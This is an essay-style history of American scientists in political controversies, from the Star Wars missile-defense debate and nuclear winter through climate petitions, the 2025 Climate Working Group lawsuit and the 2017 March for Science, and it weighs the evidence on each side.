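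Jastrow was probably right that Soviet planners would not want all their new missiles in one place. Warheads launched together from one place would reach scattered American targets at different times, which would spoil a surprise attack. The critics' argument about burn time was better supported. A later study ordered by SDI officials found that new Soviet missiles would leave the defensive weapons much less time, according to a press clipping in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library (2025). The officials accepted the study's technical assumptions but thought the Soviet Union would need longer to alter its missiles.

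Burn time is still central to the American plan for orbiting interceptors, now part of President Trump's Golden Dome program. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) identifies it as a key factor in the fleet's size and cost. These interceptors would ram missiles rather than burn them, but they have the same absentee problem. A 2012 National Academies study, cited in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs*, estimated that even a minimal system against a few North Korean missiles would cost $300 billion.

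### What the error cost the critics

The union's scientists wrote that their mistakes had "hardly any bearing" on their overall assessment. This was true of their main argument, because decoys, extra missiles and attacks on the satellites would be a problem for a fleet of any size. But they had also argued that the plan was impractical even without a Soviet response, and the corrections badly weakened that claim. At Jastrow's figure of a billion dollars a satellite, the fleet would cost $300 billion instead of $2.4 trillion.

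The panel had made a second large error, calculating that the accelerator for a particle-beam weapon would weigh 40,000 tons. Jastrow put the correct weight at 25 tons. He did not accuse the critics of lying, but argued that they disliked the plan on other grounds and had checked their results less carefully when the numbers came out as they expected. He suggested that they might have looked much harder at a calculation that required only ten satellites. This is a plausible account of how honest experts make one-sided mistakes, and Bethe had indeed said before the union published its report that the defense could not work.

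The union corrected both errors publicly within five weeks, in Garwin's testimony to the Senate. Donald Kerr, the director of Los Alamos, explained the mistakes at the same hearing but said the union had "done a service to the country in raising these issues". Jastrow complained that the union never told the press how much more practical the plan looked after the corrections. The magazine *Science 84* was still citing 2,400 satellites months later.

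Jastrow's own mistakes also favored his side. He accused Garwin of hiding from the senators how much weight the particle-beam correction saved, but Garwin's written testimony included the words "saving a great deal of weight", which the union said the stenographer had missed. According to the union, Jastrow's figure of 25 tons left out the heavy magnets needed to widen and aim the beam.

The errors gave supporters of SDI a way to counter the critics' prestige, though they did not ruin the union, as Kendall had feared a serious mistake might. Lowell Wood, a weapons physicist at Livermore, conceded that Bethe was one of the best physicists alive but said that he "dabbles as a military-systems analyst". Wood also complained that secrecy rules kept the laboratories from answering the critics in public. Outsiders could not check such claims, and the secret evidence was not always as good as its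 supporters suggested. In 1987 it emerged that Roy Woodruff, who had run Livermore's weapons program, had objected to the optimistic accounts of the X-ray laser that Wood and Edward Teller gave to officials.

The union's publicity did not help it look impartial. *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, a 1985 report in Physics Today, describes a $90,000 campaign that included a television commercial in which a boy with a teddy bear sang "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" until an explosion lit the sky. A newspaper advertisement called the program technologically naive, militarily foolhardy, economically ruinous and morally repugnant, though physicists had special authority only on the first of these claims.

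About 1,000 scientists had signed the union's appeal by then, including 54 Nobel laureates. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, refused to sign. *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* quotes him as saying, "The only defensible position for a scientist is to await the data." *The Politics of Some Scientists*, a column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, dismissed the scientists' case as political opinion. That was unfair, since their case included calculations, but the advertisement had made the charge easier to believe.

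### The George C. Marshall Institute

Jastrow founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 with two other physicists, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg. It was a small advocacy group with its own staff, and its authority came from the men who ran it. Seitz, Bethe's co-author in 1946, had since been president of the National Academy of Sciences and of Rockefeller University. Nierenberg had worked on the Manhattan Project and directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Jastrow was a professor at Dartmouth and a successful popular science writer. None of them could speak for physicists in general, but journalists could now call the institute when they wanted to quote an eminent scientist who supported missile defense.

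The institute distributed reports, books and films in favor of SDI and held training seminars, according to bleu255's *1985 book "How to Make Nuclear Weapons Obsolete" by Robert Jastrow*, which summarizes an account by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. When public television stations were preparing a program on SDI in 1986, the institute's board urged their managers to give time to different views. It cited the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 federal policy requiring broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial public issues. Managers worried about their stations' licenses had reason to give opposing views generous airtime, though the doctrine did not require equal time. Federal regulators stopped enforcing it in 1987.

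The founders had reasons beyond loyalty to Reagan. They considered the Soviet Union a growing danger and thought it was already working hard on its own defenses. Jastrow also shared Reagan's moral objection to a policy that threatened to kill millions of Soviet civilians. He believed the public was hearing flawed calculations from famous scientists and almost nothing from the specialists who disagreed.

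Oreskes and Conway argue that the institute used the demand for balance to give a minority view more weight than its scientific support deserved, and that it later did the same with climate change. On SDI the charge is only partly fair. Whether to spend billions on missile defense was a political question with serious people on both sides, and viewers had good reason to hear both. But the program already had the support of the president, the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories, and equal time could wrongly suggest that physicists were evenly divided.

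Jastrow's own figures needed as much scrutiny as the union's. In April 1985 he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States could build a defense of "smart bullets" for $60 billion. A newsletter in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative II (5 of 6)* sets out his comparison with what the Soviet Union would have to spend to overcome it. If the defense stopped 80% of missiles, the Soviet Union would need five times as many to do the same damage. The additional 5,600 would cost about $2 trillion. But this assumes that the defense would still stop 80% of a much larger attack. If it could stop at most 1,120 missiles, which is 80% of the original 1,400, the Soviet Union could restore the original attack by adding only 1,120.

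### The research boycott and the physicists' study

SDI's managers wanted university scientists for their reputations as well as their research. One of them, James Ionson, said in 1985 that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" and might make Congress more generous. Paul Gray, the president of MIT, protested that the program was using universities as political instruments.

Physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell University responded with a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed it, including more than half the faculty of the country's twenty leading physics departments. The pledge stated that a reliable defense of the population was not technically feasible and that the program was dangerous. This made it harder for officials to claim that university scientists supported SDI,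 but the research continued because plenty of others applied for the money.

The pledge was more persuasive than an ordinary petition because signers gave up possible funding, although those who would never have applied gave up little. Most signers were not specialists in lasers or missiles, and many must have relied on the same few analyses, so the number of signers added little evidence.

The American Physical Society had meanwhile begun the kind of study that Penzias wanted. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Labs led a panel from universities, industry and government laboratories, with access to secret research. The panel reported in April 1987 that every candidate laser or particle beam needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense. It estimated that even in the best circumstances,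 it would take a decade or more of intensive research to decide whether such weapons could work and survive an attack.

This conclusion was narrower than the pledge's. The panel did not say that a defense was impossible, and its findings could support more research. But supporters of SDI found the report much harder to dismiss than the pledge, because some panel members worked in laboratories that stood to gain from the program and the report gave technical reasons that other specialists could check. SDI officials called it too pessimistic. They could also point out that it did not assess rocket interceptors, which they now hoped to deploy first.

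The society's elected council issued a statement, separate from the panel's report, opposing any early commitment to deployment. The separation was sensible because a reader could reject the council's advice and still accept the panel's measurements. The union had mixed advice and measurements in its advertisement.

### Nuclear winter

Carl Sagan, the astronomer and television presenter, was one of the six scientists who answered Jastrow in *Commentary*. He was also central to another dispute in which publicity came before the evidence. In October 1983 he announced in the magazine *Parade* and at a Washington conference that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight after a nuclear war and freeze much of the planet. His technical paper with four colleagues did not appear in *Science* until December. Its model predicted that land temperatures could fall far below freezing, but it left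 out winds and the heat stored in the oceans.

In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that the cooling would be much smaller and shorter, based on a three-dimensional model that included some of these effects. They thought the cooling could still ruin harvests, but supporters of Reagan's policies treated the revision as proof that antinuclear scientists exaggerated. Since 2007, researchers using modern climate models have found that smoke could stay in the upper atmosphere for years, longer than the models of the 1980s showed, though researchers still disagree about how much smoke would get there. Sagan may have been closer to the truth than he seemed in 1986, but in 1983 he had no model good enough to justify his confidence.

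## Climate warnings and rival groups of experts, 1988 to 2026

Climate models became central to a larger public dispute in June 1988, when James Hansen of NASA told Congress he was highly confident that greenhouse gases were already warming the planet. Later that year, two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists campaigned for action, while the founders of the George C. Marshall Institute, who had defended Reagan's missile shield, became prominent critics.

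### Assessment and recommendation

The IPCC assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Its authors report what scientists know and where they disagree, and outside experts and governments then review the drafts. The rules that the IPCC (1998) adopted in Vienna, and has since amended, require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy" and to represent differing scientific views when the panel cannot reach consensus. The IPCC (2010) says it aims to provide information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". A report may estimate how a carbon tax would affect emissions, but it should not tell a government to pass one.

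Governments approve the short Summary for Policymakers word by word but only "accept" the long chapters behind it, which means they trust the authors to have dealt properly with reviewers' comments. A government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it later, so the summaries are useful in climate treaty negotiations.

In Pielke's terms the panel is a committee of arbiters, and it tries to be an honest broker when it compares ways of cutting emissions. Mahony, in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, argues that it must keep renegotiating the line between relevance and prescription because governments draw it in different places. For example, reviewers disagreed about a later version of the chapter containing the "burning embers" chart, which uses deepening colors to show how risks grow with temperature. An American reviewer found the chapter far too prescriptive, while a German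 reviewer wanted more about the proposed limit of 2°C. Caution can also keep useful information out of the panel's reports. The 2007 report left out extreme but very uncertain projections of sea-level rise, which a coastal city's leaders might well have wanted to see.

### The World Scientists' Warning

In November 1992 the union released a statement that did tell governments what to do. Kendall (1992), in *1992 World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, wrote that humanity and nature were "on a collision course" and that only "one or a few decades" remained to change direction. He made five demands:

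- control environmentally damaging activities, partly by moving away from fossil fuels and halting deforestation
- manage energy, water and other resources more efficiently
- stabilize population through better living conditions and voluntary family planning
- reduce and eventually eliminate poverty
- ensure sexual equality and women's control over their own reproductive decisions

The warning was more cautious about the climate than Hansen had been. Kendall called predictions of warming "still uncertain", with effects "ranging from tolerable to very severe", and argued that the uncertainty did not excuse delay. He was less careful about population. He cited a World Bank estimate that the population would not level off below 12.4 billion, but the United Nations now expects a peak of a little over 10 billion. The union today calls the text's emphasis on population "deeply problematic" and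 says it gave only cursory attention to consumption in rich countries. The criticism about consumption is a little unfair to Kendall, who told those countries to cut their "overconsumption" greatly.

The union asked members of leading science academies on several continents to sign the warning, to show that scientists from rich and poor countries agreed. The Union of Concerned Scientists (1994) reported more than 1,600 signers from 70 countries, including 104 Nobel laureates, and it now gives a total of about 1,700. But according to Peace Magazine's *World scientists' warning to humanity*, the media "virtually ignored" the document.

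### The Marshall Institute's calculations

The Marshall Institute published its first report on warming in 1989. The report began a counter-mobilization, in which opponents of a movement recruit scientists to dispute its experts. Jastrow (1992) explained the institute's reasoning in *What Happened to the Greenhouse Effect?* The world had warmed by about half a degree Celsius in a century, but most of the rise came before 1940, and two-thirds of the greenhouse gases entered the atmosphere after that, so something else must have caused at least part of the warming. This was a reasonable objection at the time, and a National Academies study cited the 1989 report among the challenges to conventional views.

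The institute next tried to set an upper limit on future warming. The gases added so far were equivalent to a 50% increase in carbon dioxide. If they had caused all of the half degree of warming so far, a further doubling should add only about one degree. A more detailed calculation gave 1.1°C, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 2.5°C. Jastrow then turned to thirteen years of satellite measurements, which showed warming of 0.06°C per decade, where the models had predicted 0.3°C. He divided the IPCC's estimate by five and concluded that the world would warm by half a degree over most of a century, and that this was too little to justify a carbon tax.

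The warming to date did not set an upper limit on what the gases would eventually cause, because the oceans take decades to warm and sulfate pollution was hiding some of the gases' effect by reflecting sunlight. The satellite record was also only thirteen years long, and researchers later found errors in it that had hidden some warming. The surface has since warmed by about 0.2°C per decade, so the models' figure was about 50% too high and Jastrow's was too low by a factor of three. The half degree of warming he expected over most of a century took about 25 years.

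Jastrow also noticed that experts' forecasts of sea-level rise had fallen from 25 feet to three feet and then to one. He extended the trend and "predicted" that they would soon forecast a fall in sea level. He was pleased when a January 1992 paper in *Science* forecast one, but the sea has continued to rise.

### The Heidelberg Appeal

A few days before the United Nations Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, a group of scientists and other intellectuals released the Heidelberg Appeal. The signers supported the summit's aims but warned of "an irrational ideology" opposed to scientific and industrial progress. *Rio* (1993), a French journal's collection of the rival appeals, reprints the full text, which never mentions climate change. Campaigners who later cited the appeal as evidence of scientific doubt about warming were therefore claiming support the signers had not given.

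Lawyers who responded to the appeal counted 264 scientists among the first signers, mostly chemists, biologists and doctors. The French signers also included a former prime minister, Raymond Barre, and the playwright Eugène Ionesco. A group of ecologists complained that Nobel laureates from distant fields had attacked a science they did not understand, and alleged that worried industrialists had arranged the meeting. *The Heidelberg Appeal*, a supporters' account, denies that the appeal was a statement of corporate interests and says that more than 4,000 people eventually signed it, including over 70 Nobel laureates. Several laureates signed both this appeal and the union's warning. They may have seen no conflict, since a person can want both fewer emissions and less hostility to industry, but their signatures reveal little about their views on any particular policy.

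### Seitz's attack on Santer

The IPCC's second report, released in June 1996, cautiously concluded that the evidence, on balance, pointed to "a discernible human influence on global climate". Much of the support came from Chapter 8, whose lead author was Benjamin Santer, a climate scientist little known to the public. On June 12 Frederick Seitz, then chairman of the Marshall Institute, accused Santer in the *Wall Street Journal* of altering the chapter after governments had accepted it. In *A Major Deception on Global Warming*, Seitz (1996) said he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review. He had not contacted Santer before publishing. When a reporter asked, Seitz acknowledged that the institute's own pamphlets on warming were not peer-reviewed.

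Santer had changed the chapter after governments accepted it in Madrid in November 1995. He revised it in early December to answer comments from reviewers and delegates. He also removed a concluding summary because no other chapter had one. The full panel accepted the whole report in Rome later that month. Santer and 40 colleagues replied to Seitz that the rules required such revisions. The newspaper cut their letter before printing it, and Hallgren later published the original in *BAMS Open Letter* with the cuts marked.

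Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, found that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance. Stephen Schneider was not neutral, since he had signed Santer's letter, but this makes his admission that the rules were unclear more believable. None of the 96 countries represented in Madrid supported the complaint. The journal *Nature* judged the charges generally false, though it thought the edits might have subtly shifted the chapter toward the report's conclusions.

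Seitz had found a real gap in the rules, but it was not evidence of fraud. His article did not stop the United States from announcing a few weeks later, at the July round of climate negotiations in Geneva, that it would support binding limits on emissions. The American delegate quoted the report at length. Santer spent most of that summer defending himself instead of doing research. The evidence for his conclusion has since become much stronger, and in 2021 the IPCC called human influence on warming unequivocal.

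### The Oregon Petition and the value of a signature

In 1998 Seitz endorsed a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set those limits. The union had supported action at Kyoto with its *World Scientists' Call for Action* (1997), which more than 1,500 scientists signed. The Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organization run by the chemist Arthur Robinson, mailed the rival petition to scientists across the United States. Seitz's covering letter identified him as a past president of the National Academy of Sciences. The package included an article by Robinson and three others, formatted almost identically to the academy's journal. The council of the National Academy of Sciences (1998) responded that the academy had nothing to do with the petition, that no peer-reviewed journal had published the article, and that the petition did not reflect the academy's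 own reports.

The signers agreed that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic heating. Snopes gives the number of signers as 31,487, of whom 9,029 had doctorates and 12,715 had only a bachelor's degree. According to Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics, the organizers accepted anyone with at least a bachelor's degree in a wide range of fields. They found it hard to check names that arrived by mail, and pranksters got the pop singer Geri Halliwell onto the early list as a microbiologist.

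In 2001 *Scientific American* sampled 30 of the roughly 1,400 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related field, and identified 26. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six would no longer sign it, three did not remember it, five did not reply and one had died. Only one of the eleven was an active climate researcher. The sample was small, but it suggests that the number of knowledgeable supporters was far below the headline figure.

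The total is also a poor measure of scientific opinion because so many people were eligible to sign. Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt* estimates that about 10.6 million Americans had earned a qualifying degree since 1971. If 99% of them accepted the mainstream view, the remaining 1% would still number 106,000, more than three times as many as signed. The signers' share, 0.3%, does not prove that sceptics were a tiny minority either, although the website treats it as proof. Most of the 10.6 million never received a petition card, so the absence of their signatures does not show that they disagreed with the petition.

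| | World Scientists' Warning | Heidelberg Appeal | Oregon Petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Mainly members of science academies | Scientists, politicians and other intellectuals | Americans with a science degree |
| Number | About 1,700 | 264 at first, later more than 4,000 | 31,487 |
| Could outsiders check the names? | Yes, against academy membership lists | Yes, for well-known signers | With difficulty |
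| Request | Five broad social and environmental changes | Policy based on science and free of "irrational" ideas | Rejection of the Kyoto Protocol |

The union's warning does better on its signers' qualifications and identity but shares other weaknesses. The union did not report how many academy members declined to sign. A Nobel Prize in physics or medicine does not qualify someone to forecast fish catches or decide how to reduce poverty, and few signers can have studied all the subjects in the text. The warning is good evidence that many eminent scientists were worried about the environment, but a reader would need the underlying research to judge its individual claims. Its successor, *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2017), gathered 15,364 signers, nine times as many. The Alliance of World Scientists, which collects names for a later warning, accepts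 graduate students from any science, which has made the list longer but somewhat less expert.

Publication records are a better measure of specialist opinion. In a 2010 study reported by Scientific American, William Anderegg, Schneider and others found that researchers unconvinced by the evidence for human-caused warming made up only 2.5% of the 200 most prolific climate authors. Sceptics could object that journals were biased against them. Anderegg and his colleagues sorted people partly by the public statements they had signed, and one of the climate scientists who run RealClimate (2010) thought some of the classifications were inappropriate because such lists invite guilt by association.

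### Why eminent physicists took this side

In their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway attribute the physicists' opposition to political belief. Seitz, William Nierenberg and their ally Fred Singer were committed anticommunists who came to see environmental regulation as a step toward socialism. In extracts reproduced by Sceptic Watch (2013), the historians blame America's failure to act partly on confusion that these men created. The best evidence for the historians' account is that several of the same people also played down acid rain, ozone damage or the harm from tobacco smoke. These subjects share little science, but all led to demands for regulation.

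One part of the case, Nierenberg's role in a 1983 academy study of carbon dioxide, is disputed. He chaired the study, which recommended no immediate change in energy policy. Oreskes, Conway and a colleague argued that he had deliberately altered its summary to play down the concerns of other physical scientists on the committee. His son and two co-authors rejected this reading (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel 2010).

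The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen's 2008 study of the institute's three founders put more weight on their lost standing. Physicists of their generation had advised presidents and enjoyed generous budgets after the war. From the 1960s on, environmentalists and opponents of nuclear power challenged their authority, and newer fields gained influence. In Lahsen's account, the founders were defending an older idea of science and progress, and were confident they could judge climate modelers' work from outside the field. This helps explain their tone, but political belief separates the two camps better than lost status does. Hans Bethe and Henry Kendall belonged to the same elite and took the other side on missile defense, and Kendall wrote the warning.

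Industry money probably did more to spread the sceptics' claims than to draw the Marshall Institute's founders into politics. The Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby, was circulating the charges against Santer before Seitz's article appeared. DeSmog, a site that campaigns against climate sceptics, describes the institute as "Exxon-backed" in *Oregon Petition*. But the founders had already supported missile defense, in which oil companies had no particular stake, so industry money is unlikely to have been their original motive.

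Jastrow's own explanation was that warming was a technical question with large consequences for policy, and that the models were too crude to settle it. He wrote that one model predicted as much rain in the Sahara as in Scotland. He also knew the field and had encouraged Hansen to start working on the Earth's climate. These were respectable grounds for doubt in 1989, but they became less convincing as the world warmed faster than the institute had forecast. The institute continued to oppose limits on emissions, which suggests that dislike of regulation mattered more than the quality of the models.

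### The Climate Working Group

The Marshall Institute closed in 2015, and its climate work passed to the CO2 Coalition, a new group led by the Princeton physicist William Happer. Like the Oregon petitioners, the coalition argues that more carbon dioxide brings benefits. Sceptics gained a more direct route to policy in March 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright began recruiting a five-member Climate Working Group to provide material for an attack on the endangerment finding. In that 2009 decision, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) determined that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The EPA had used the finding to support limits on emissions from cars, power plants and oil and gas operations.

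The members knew more about climate than the Marshall Institute's founders had. John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer are climate scientists, and Christy and Spencer had produced the satellite record that Jastrow used in 1992. Steven Koonin is a physicist and a former chief scientist of the oil company BP, and Ross McKitrick is an economist. According to the Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists' *Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Mandamus Relief* (2025), Wright chose all five for their skepticism and kept the group secret until July 29, 2025. Its report appeared that day with the EPA's proposal to repeal the finding, and the proposal cited the report 22 times.

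The IPCC takes years over a report and sends drafts to hundreds of outside reviewers, whereas the working group delivered its report to the EPA within about two months. More than 85 climate scientists soon published a long rebuttal, accusing the group of choosing evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies. In September the National Academies concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. Other scientists signed an open letter about the finding. The American Geophysical Union's *Endangerment Letter Signees* lists a post or institution for most of them, so readers can check who they are.

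The Environmental Defense Fund, a large environmental group, and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on August 12, 2025. The union said in the complaint that it represented the scientific community. It counted 610,000 members, of whom just over 20,000 belonged to its network of scientists and other experts. The plaintiffs relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires the government to announce outside advisory committees, open their records and meetings, and balance their membership.

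Government emails released during the case showed how closely the group had worked with the agency it was advising. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes an April 2025 message from an Energy Department official telling the members that the "EPA will wait for this work". One member had circulated an essay explaining why the government might prefer to attack the finding without a science paper.

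On January 30, 2026, Judge William Young ruled for the plaintiffs. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports his finding that the group was a federal advisory committee and that the law applied to it. He decided how the government must obtain outside advice, not whether the group's advice was correct. A balanced committee meeting in public could have lawfully published the same claims. The union's president, Gretchen Goldman, welcomed the judgment in a statement that also called the report "thoroughly debunked". The evidence for that description came from the scientists' rebuttal and the National Academies, not from the ruling.

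The ruling had helped discredit the working group, but the EPA still repealed the endangerment finding two weeks later. In the final rule, the agency said it was not relying on the group's report. It still argued that regulating vehicle emissions would be futile, but it replaced the group's work with a new analysis, according to a court motion quoted in Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026).

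States, cities and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which received the first petition on February 18. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a post on a lawyer's blog hostile to the finding, reports that in April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that environmental and health groups also challenged the EPA's procedure in June. On July 29 about twenty states and their allies asked the appeals court to pause the main case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo its new analysis. By mid-August the court had not decided the preliminary motions or set a schedule for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), a post on a sceptics' blog.

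## How American science organizations came to be linked with one party, 2004 to 2026

In 2004, the Union of Concerned Scientists accused President George W. Bush's administration of misusing science, 21 years before it sued another Republican administration over the Climate Working Group. On February 18, it published a report on the Bush administration and a statement signed by 62 prominent scientists, 20 of them Nobel laureates. According to its *2004 Scientist Statement on Restoring Scientific Integrity to Federal Policy Making* (2008), 15,000 scientists signed over the next four years. The list eventually included 52 Nobel laureates and 195 members of the National Academies.

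The signers accused officials of censoring government scientists, disbanding advisory committees and filling others with people who were unqualified or had conflicts of interest. They conceded that earlier administrations had sometimes done the same, but "not so systematically nor on so wide a front". They gave no count of earlier cases, so readers could not check the comparison.

The idea for the statement came from a closed meeting of about 20 scientists in the fall of 2003, according to Physics Today's *Bush Administration Accused of Misusing Science* (2004). Kurt Gottfried, who had rewritten the union's first manifesto in 1968 and now chaired its board, said that none of the scientists he approached disagreed with the text. Some still declined to sign because they found it too blunt or feared losing their influence with officials.

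### Marburger's reply

John Marburger, Bush's science adviser, was a physicist and a Democrat who had directed Brookhaven National Laboratory. On the day the statement appeared, Marburger (2004), in *Statement from President Bush's Science Advisor*, called it a "miscellany of criticisms", many of them already made by partisan politicians and advocacy groups. He sent Congress a longer rebuttal on April 2. The Bush administration's *Administration Summary Response* (2004) answers the union point by point, and these are five of the exchanges:

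| Union's charge | Administration's reply |
|---|---|
| The White House interfered with the climate section of a 2003 EPA report, which the agency then dropped | A 205-page research plan, published a month later, covered the subject better than the EPA's four pages |
| The EPA copied industry language into a proposed rule | Copying without citation was "unfortunate" but did not affect the science |
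| Officials gave industry influence over a panel on lead poisoning | The departing members had served out their terms, and the panel's makeup did not affect the lead guidelines |
| The Army rejected a science adviser because he had donated to John McCain's presidential campaign | Officials turn down nominees for various reasons, and the man still advised the military as a consultant |
| The Agriculture Department stopped a scientist from speaking about the health risks of hog farms | He had no data or expertise on human health |

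The reply was strongest on appointments. Two of the disbanded committees had reached the end of their charters, and the administration had chosen one of the experts the union thought it had rejected. The reply was weaker on the EPA report. The existence of a longer document elsewhere did not show that the White House had left the EPA's scientists alone, though that document may have been useful to readers. Gottfried said that a leaked agency memorandum described the White House's demands, and he called Marburger's explanation "not plausible" in Physics Today's *Marburger Refutes Claims That Bush Administration Misuses Science* (2004). The administration never denied that the donation was the reason for its decision on the Army nominee.

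Marburger also pointed out that federal research spending had risen by 44% since 2001. Critics replied that most of the increase went to defense. Neither point had much to do with the charge, since a government can pay for research generously and still suppress some of the results. The union issued a detailed response on April 19 and stood by its findings. NASA's inspector general later supported at least part of its case, concluding in 2008 that NASA's press office had played down or misrepresented the agency's climate research between 2004 and 2006.

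### The 2004 election

The union did not endorse a presidential candidate, but its complaint soon became part of the campaign. In June, John Kerry, the Democratic nominee, called Bush's White House "one of the most anti-science administrations", according to BioEd Online. On June 21, 48 Nobel laureates endorsed him. Henry Kelly, the president of the Federation of American Scientists, helped collect their signatures and later represented Kerry's campaign at a public forum on science policy.

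Burton Richter, a physicist who also helped collect the names, said the laureates and the union were not working together. Physics Today's *Push for Kerry by Scientists Draws Republican Ire* (2004) reports that Republicans treated them as one group anyway. Representative Nick Smith, who chaired the House subcommittee on research, called the laureates "passionate liberal ideologues". He later noted that Barbra Streisand's foundation had given money to the union, and compared the union's signers to the singer. Vice President Cheney's office pointed out that 16 of the 48 laureates had given money to Democratic candidates. Richter answered that 32 had not, though the number who had given to Republicans would have been a more telling comparison.

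Richter did not fit Smith's description well, because he had published an article supporting Bush's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol. Harold Varmus, a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), fit it better. He said that he and many others supported Kerry partly because of the Iraq war and the administration's social and economic policies. His candor was admirable, but it made the endorsement harder to present as a defense of science.

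In September a new group, Scientists and Engineers for Change, announced that at least 25 scientists would give lectures in ten contested states about Bush's treatment of science. The Taipei Times (2004) reported that the group had a budget of $100,000 and no direct ties to Kerry's campaign. One speaker, the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, was a registered Republican. But nine of the group's members had signed the laureates' endorsement, and several had signed the union's statement, so audiences would have had trouble separating the union's complaint about censorship from the campaign against Bush.

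Robert Walker, a former Republican congressman who spoke for Bush's campaign at the forum Kelly attended, warned that scientists who mixed the two would provoke a "push back". *Scientists and Political Involvement* (2004), a transcript published by the American Institute of Physics, records his explanation that members of Congress looking for waste could always ridicule a research grant, and that "when you practice politics, you practice politics". Kelly objected that this sounded like a threat to punish scientists for raising concerns, which Walker denied.

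Walker also told the audience that the union had attacked the first President Bush in the same way in 1992, with 1,700 signers. He was describing the *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, but it came out after that year's election and called on every country to act. His mistake suggests that Republicans already readily saw anything from the union as campaign literature.

Scientists had also organized against a Republican candidate in 1964, when Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey enrolled 50,000 members and raised half a million dollars to defeat Barry Goldwater. Some of them later had misgivings about taking part in partisan politics, according to a history quoted by The New Atlantis (2004), and most stayed out of the elections that followed. The 2004 campaign was smaller, but scientists remained involved in electoral politics after it.

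### Science Debate 2008

In November 2007, six people asked the presidential candidates of both parties to debate science policy. Within weeks, 38,000 people had signed their petition, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and the National Academies became cosponsors. *Science on the Campaign Trail*, an account by two of the effort's founders in Issues in Science and Technology, reports a poll in which 85% of Americans wanted such a debate, with almost no difference between the parties.

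The candidates refused to debate, although they attended forums on faith. The organizers then cut about 3,400 questions from the public to 14 and showed those to both campaigns in advance so that nobody would suspect a trap. Barack Obama answered in August and McCain, by then the Republican nominee, in September. Reporters could compare what the two men said about research budgets, stem cells and the climate.

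In Pielke's terms this was close to honest brokering, because the organizers informed voters about the choices without recommending one. It helped that the candidates were not far apart, since McCain also favored limits on carbon emissions. Individual scientists still endorsed candidates, and Varmus led 61 Nobel laureates in support of Obama.

### The March for Science

Volunteers began planning the March for Science in January 2017, in the first days of Donald Trump's presidency, when many researchers feared budget cuts and censorship. They held it on April 22 in Washington and some 600 other places. The organizers first presented it as apolitical but soon disagreed about what that meant.

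An early statement on diversity set off the dispute. Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, accused the March for Science organizers of "hard-left rhetoric", according to Gizmodo's *What the Hell Happened to the March for Science*. The organizers also posted, then deleted, a message that listed colonization, racism, immigration and economic justice among "scientific issues". Seattle Weekly reported that the message led some people to call the march a farce, and that deleting it infuriated others. BuzzFeed News counted four diversity statements in about a month. Jonathan Berman, the lead organizer, told a reporter that the march was a protest but "not a political protest", and later retracted that description.

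The volunteers disagreed about the march's message, as coalition members typically do. Some wanted to lobby for research money. One of them, the web consultant Shane Morris, left because he considered the march the wrong place to discuss equality, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. Others thought science had excluded women and minorities for so long that a march in its defense had to say so. Many of the people willing to march cared about more than funding, but a message limited to funding would have been easier for Republicans to accept. In a 2016 survey cited by Good Authority, research was among the least partisan of more than 20 areas of public spending, while the environment was one of the three most partisan.

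By April the organizers were calling the march political but "explicitly nonpartisan", which their list of partners made hard to believe. The Washington Times (2017) pointed out that one partner, NextGen Climate, was funded by the Democratic donor Tom Steyer. Reason, a libertarian magazine, noted that another partner was recruiting scientists to run for office as Democrats.

Meanwhile, the large scientific societies had to decide whether to support the March for Science. AAAS, with about 100,000 members, had been "on the fence", according to CEO Update's *Science association announces partnership with upcoming protest*. It joined on February 23, along with the American Geophysical Union, which had about 60,000 members. The union's leaders, Davidson and Bell, said they had reviewed the march's principles and planned activities before endorsing the main event in Washington. The American Chemical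 Society and the Society for Neuroscience were still undecided that week, but on March 2 the neuroscience society's president encouraged members to take part. Another 63 organizations had joined by mid-March, according to Kwon's *March for Science Gains Support from Scientific Societies*.

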